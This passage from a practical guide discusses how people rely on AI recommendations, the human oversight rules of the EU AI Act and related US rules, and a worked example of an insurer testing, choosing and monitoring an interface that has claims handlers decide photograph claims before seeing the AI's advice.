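The research behind such advice is mixed. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu) reviews about 50 papers. In one experiment, highlighting a language model's low-probability words more than doubled the accuracy of people using it to research cars. In another, the same kind of highlighting didn't help programmers using AI code suggestions, but highlighting the code they would probably need to edit helped them finish faster and write better code.

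A designer should highlight the text that users need to check or change, which may not be the text to which the model assigned a low probability. Even this advice would be wrong if users treated the unhighlighted text as safe and it contained the most serious errors.

Other strategies have similar drawbacks. In one of the experiments, people who saw background information from outside the AI agreed with its wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for those who didn't. But the information also made people more confident in their own wrong judgements. When an AI criticised its own summaries, people found 50% more mistakes, though seeing more mistakes can make them think less of the summaries.

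Passi and colleagues advise against using every strategy at once, because each takes effort, and recommend testing the chosen ones with real users and tasks. A team that compares its results with theirs should check their definitions. They count agreement with any correct output as correct reliance on the AI, even if the person had already reached the same answer, and disagreement with any incorrect output as correct self-reliance. In the loan test, interface A would score 95% for correct reliance on the AI and 15% for correct self-reliance, whereas its RAIR is 82% and its RSR is 25%.

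### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for *high-risk* AI systems, which include systems that assess people's credit. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
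- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard or override the output "in any particular situation";
- stop the system.

The requirements to understand the system's limits and be aware of automation bias are general. Those on interpreting and overriding outputs apply to single cases, but they only require that people be able to do so. An officer who knew about automation bias and had an override button, but always used it on the wrong applications, might still satisfy the wording of these requirements.

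Article 14 requires people to check each case for only one use of AI, remote biometric identification (such as recognising faces from a distance). Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border-control uses.

Awareness of automation bias alone is unlikely to be enough. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had been trained in AI and still did much worse when its advice contained errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act gives providers too much of the responsibility for addressing design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. For example, a provider can warn loan officers about automation bias but can't reduce the number of files the bank expects them to finish each day.

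*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A bank that kept only the legal minimum couldn't evaluate its officers' reliance, because loans take years to go bad and a log of recommendations and final decisions doesn't include the officers' first answers.

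None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as credit and employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as the European Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also relaxes a general duty on training. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but must take measures to support that understanding.

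In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't meet this condition, which concerns decisions about individual patients. But the exemption applies even if clinicians don't do the review, and in experiments people often didn't open the sources.

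Under a 2024 American Bar Association opinion that Williams describes, how much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task, and she may check less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. That is sensible, but Williams found that hardly any such testing exists for legal AI. Courts and bar associations have instead prescribed training, checklists and careful review.

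Legal compliance is therefore weak evidence that a design works, but it is still necessary. Wherever Article 14 applies, a bank must make effective oversight possible, even if it would get more decisions right by always following its model.

### Count who is right on which cases

For example, an insurer might use an AI to sort claims for water damage to homes. The AI recommends either paying a claim immediately or investigating it, and a claims handler decides.

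The insurer needs to know how well the AI and the handlers each do alone. It can't learn this from its ordinary records, because it doesn't find out whether the claims it paid without an investigation were valid. It therefore picks 1,000 recent claims at random and has specialists investigate all of them. Handlers who haven't seen these claims decide them without the AI, and the AI makes its recommendations separately.

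| | Claims with photographs | Other claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 130 | 650 | 780 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 105 | 120 |
| Only the handler right | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Neither right | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The AI is right on 900 claims and the handlers on 830. The insurer might conclude from these totals alone that handlers should always follow the AI.

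The counts would be a poor guide for the insurer if future claims differed from those in the sample. For example, a sample from a dry summer would provide little evidence of how well the AI will handle claims for burst pipes in winter.

### Find out what people know that the AI doesn't

The insurer next needs to find out why handlers were right on the 50 claims that the AI got wrong. An analyst reads the files and finds that 40 contain photographs, whereas the AI is given only the claim form and the customer's history. In one file, the customer reports a leak from last week, but the photograph shows mould that must have taken months to grow.

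Handlers are more accurate than the AI on claims with photographs, where they are right on 170 of 200 and the AI on 145. The AI is more accurate on the rest, where it is right on 755 of 800 and handlers on 660. The insurer should confirm this pattern on new claims before designing around it, since anyone who searches 50 files for a pattern will probably find one. If there were no pattern, the insurer would have no basis for asking handlers to override the AI on particular claims.

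Asking handlers to review the AI's reasons wouldn't solve the problem. Williams distinguishes errors that are present in an AI's output, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a relevant case missing from a legal draft. A reader can check the citation, but nothing in the draft points to the missing case. Similarly, the AI's explanation of a claim could get every fact right and still leave out the mould.

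The best remedy may be to give the AI the missing information. Here, the supplier needs another year to build a version that can read photographs, so the insurer looks for an interface to use until then.

### Choose the least costly design that fits the problem

The right design depends on why people can improve on the AI. The table lists designs to test first and when each would be a mistake.

| What the insurer or another organisation finds | Design to test first | When it would be wrong |
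|---|---|---|
| The AI is more accurate on every type of case | Show the recommendation plainly, or let the AI decide | The law requires a person's independent judgement, or the AI's rare errors do extreme harm |
| People are more accurate on a type of case that software can recognise | Ask people to decide first on those cases | The AI gains the information that gave people their advantage |
| People are more accurate when the AI's confidence is low | Show calibrated confidence as a frequency | The AI makes its costliest errors with high confidence |
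| People recognise errors once they see the evidence | Link each claim to the passage that supports it | The errors are omissions, or people take the link itself as proof |
| People and the AI often make the same mistake | Add a source of different evidence | The new source shares the AI's data and errors |

The insurer can recognise photograph claims automatically, so it can ask handlers to decide those before seeing the AI's answer. Doing this for all 1,000 claims would take more time and might encourage handlers to keep their wrong answers on the 105 other claims where only the AI is right. A confidence score probably wouldn't help, because the AI doesn't see the photographs and so they can't lower its score.

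Letting the AI decide the other 800 claims would be cheapest, but the insurer rejects this because it wants a named handler to answer for every decision. It shows handlers the AI's recommendation immediately, without pauses or counterarguments, because they can rarely improve on it.

### Test it against the AI alone and people alone

The insurer asks three groups of handlers to decide the same 1,000 claims. All of them see the AI's recommendation immediately on claims without photographs. On claims with photographs, one group also sees it immediately and another never sees it. Handlers in the third group decide first and see the recommendation only if it differs from their answer.

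| Right decisions | Photographs (200) | Other claims (800) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers alone | 170 | 660 | 830 |
| Always following the AI | 145 | 755 | 900 |
| Recommendation shown immediately | 157 | 747 | 904 |
| No recommendation on photograph claims | 170 | 747 | 917 |
| Delayed recommendation on photograph claims | 173 | 747 | 920 |
| Delayed recommendation, and the AI decides the other claims | 173 | 755 | 928 |

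When handlers see the recommendation immediately, they do slightly better than the AI overall. An insurer that looked only at the total could miss that these handlers get 13 fewer photograph claims right than handlers who never saw the AI's advice, so the advice is leading them to disregard what they can see.

Delaying the recommendation raises the number of right decisions on these claims from 157 to 173, a difference that would seldom arise by chance. Delaying it and hiding it differ by only three claims, which could easily be luck. Finding out which works better would take thousands more claims, so the insurer decides on other grounds and chooses the delay, which still lets handlers see the AI's warnings. The handlers and the AI disagree on 55 of the photograph claims, and reconsidering them at two minutes each adds less than two hours of work.

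The last row of the table shows that when handlers decide every claim, they get eight fewer of the other 800 right than the AI would alone, and the insurer also pays for their time. If the insurer cares more about speed and accuracy than about accountability for routine payments, it has chosen the wrong design for those claims.

The insurer also has to check what the mistakes on photograph claims cost. With the delayed recommendation, handlers changed 15 of their answers, nine for the better and six for the worse. If each of the nine avoided an unnecessary $300 investigation, and each of the six led the insurer to pay an invalid $3,000 claim, the design would produce three more correct decisions but lose the insurer $15,300. The insurer can simply compare the counts in this example because the actual changes for better and for worse involve a similar mix of mistakes.

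Finally, the insurer asks the handlers what they think. They may like the delayed recommendation less than the immediate one. If that's because they find it irritating to be contradicted, the insurer can probably accept it. But if they say they enter any first answer just to see the recommendation, the design isn't working as intended, and their good results in the test may not last once they have a full queue of claims.

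### Monitor it and decide in advance when to withdraw it

On photograph claims, the software records the handler's first answer, the AI's recommendation and the final decision. To find out whether the delayed recommendation helps, the insurer investigates only the claims where the handler changed her answer, because the recommendation can't have affected the decision on the others. The investigators don't see the handler's answers or the AI's recommendation.

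If the insurer receives 20,000 claims a year and handlers behave as they did in the test, they will change about 300 answers a year. The insurer adopts a rule that after every 100 changes, or roughly every four months, it withdraws the delayed recommendation if fewer than half were improvements. If 60% of changes are really improvements, as in the test, the insurer has about a 2% chance of withdrawing a useful design after any one batch. If only 40% are, it has about a 97% chance of catching the problem after the first batch. If one kind of mistake turns out to cost much more than the other, the rule should compare money saved and lost instead.

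This rule assumes that handlers still take their first answers seriously. To check this, the insurer withholds the recommendation on a small random share of photograph claims, tells the handlers it is doing so, and compares their accuracy on those claims with the accuracy of their first answers on the rest.

The insurer also has handlers decide 2% of the other claims (about 320 a year) without the AI, and investigates all of them. It uses the results to update the original counts. If the AI is no longer more accurate than the handlers on these claims, the insurer stops showing the AI's recommendations immediately and repeats the baseline study.

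Investigations take weeks, so it is also useful to track how often handlers give way when they disagree with the AI. In the test, they did so in 15 of 55 disagreements, or 27%. If that rate suddenly doubled, the insurer should look into it straight away. It shouldn't withdraw the design on that evidence alone, because the AI might have improved.

An update to the AI, a new type of policy or a change in the claim form is a reason to count again, even without a warning sign. For example, once the AI can read photographs, handlers may no longer have a reason to decide those claims first.

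Someone must also have the authority to act. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, advice from an association of privacy professionals, recommends that a company using AI to route insurance claims record why it does or doesn't consider the system high-risk. It adds that the company should be able to name the reviewer and state what she may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom she informs, because an organisational chart isn't evidence of human oversight. The insurer therefore writes down that its head of claims can switch off the recommendations without the supplier's agreement, and that she must do so when the withdrawal rule is met.

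A small insurer with 1,000 claims a year couldn't use the same rule, because its handlers would need almost seven years to change 100 answers. It could pool its results with other insurers that use the same AI and a similar interface. If it can't, it has little chance of finding out whether the delayed recommendation does harm, and it may be safer for its handlers to assess the photograph claims without the AI.
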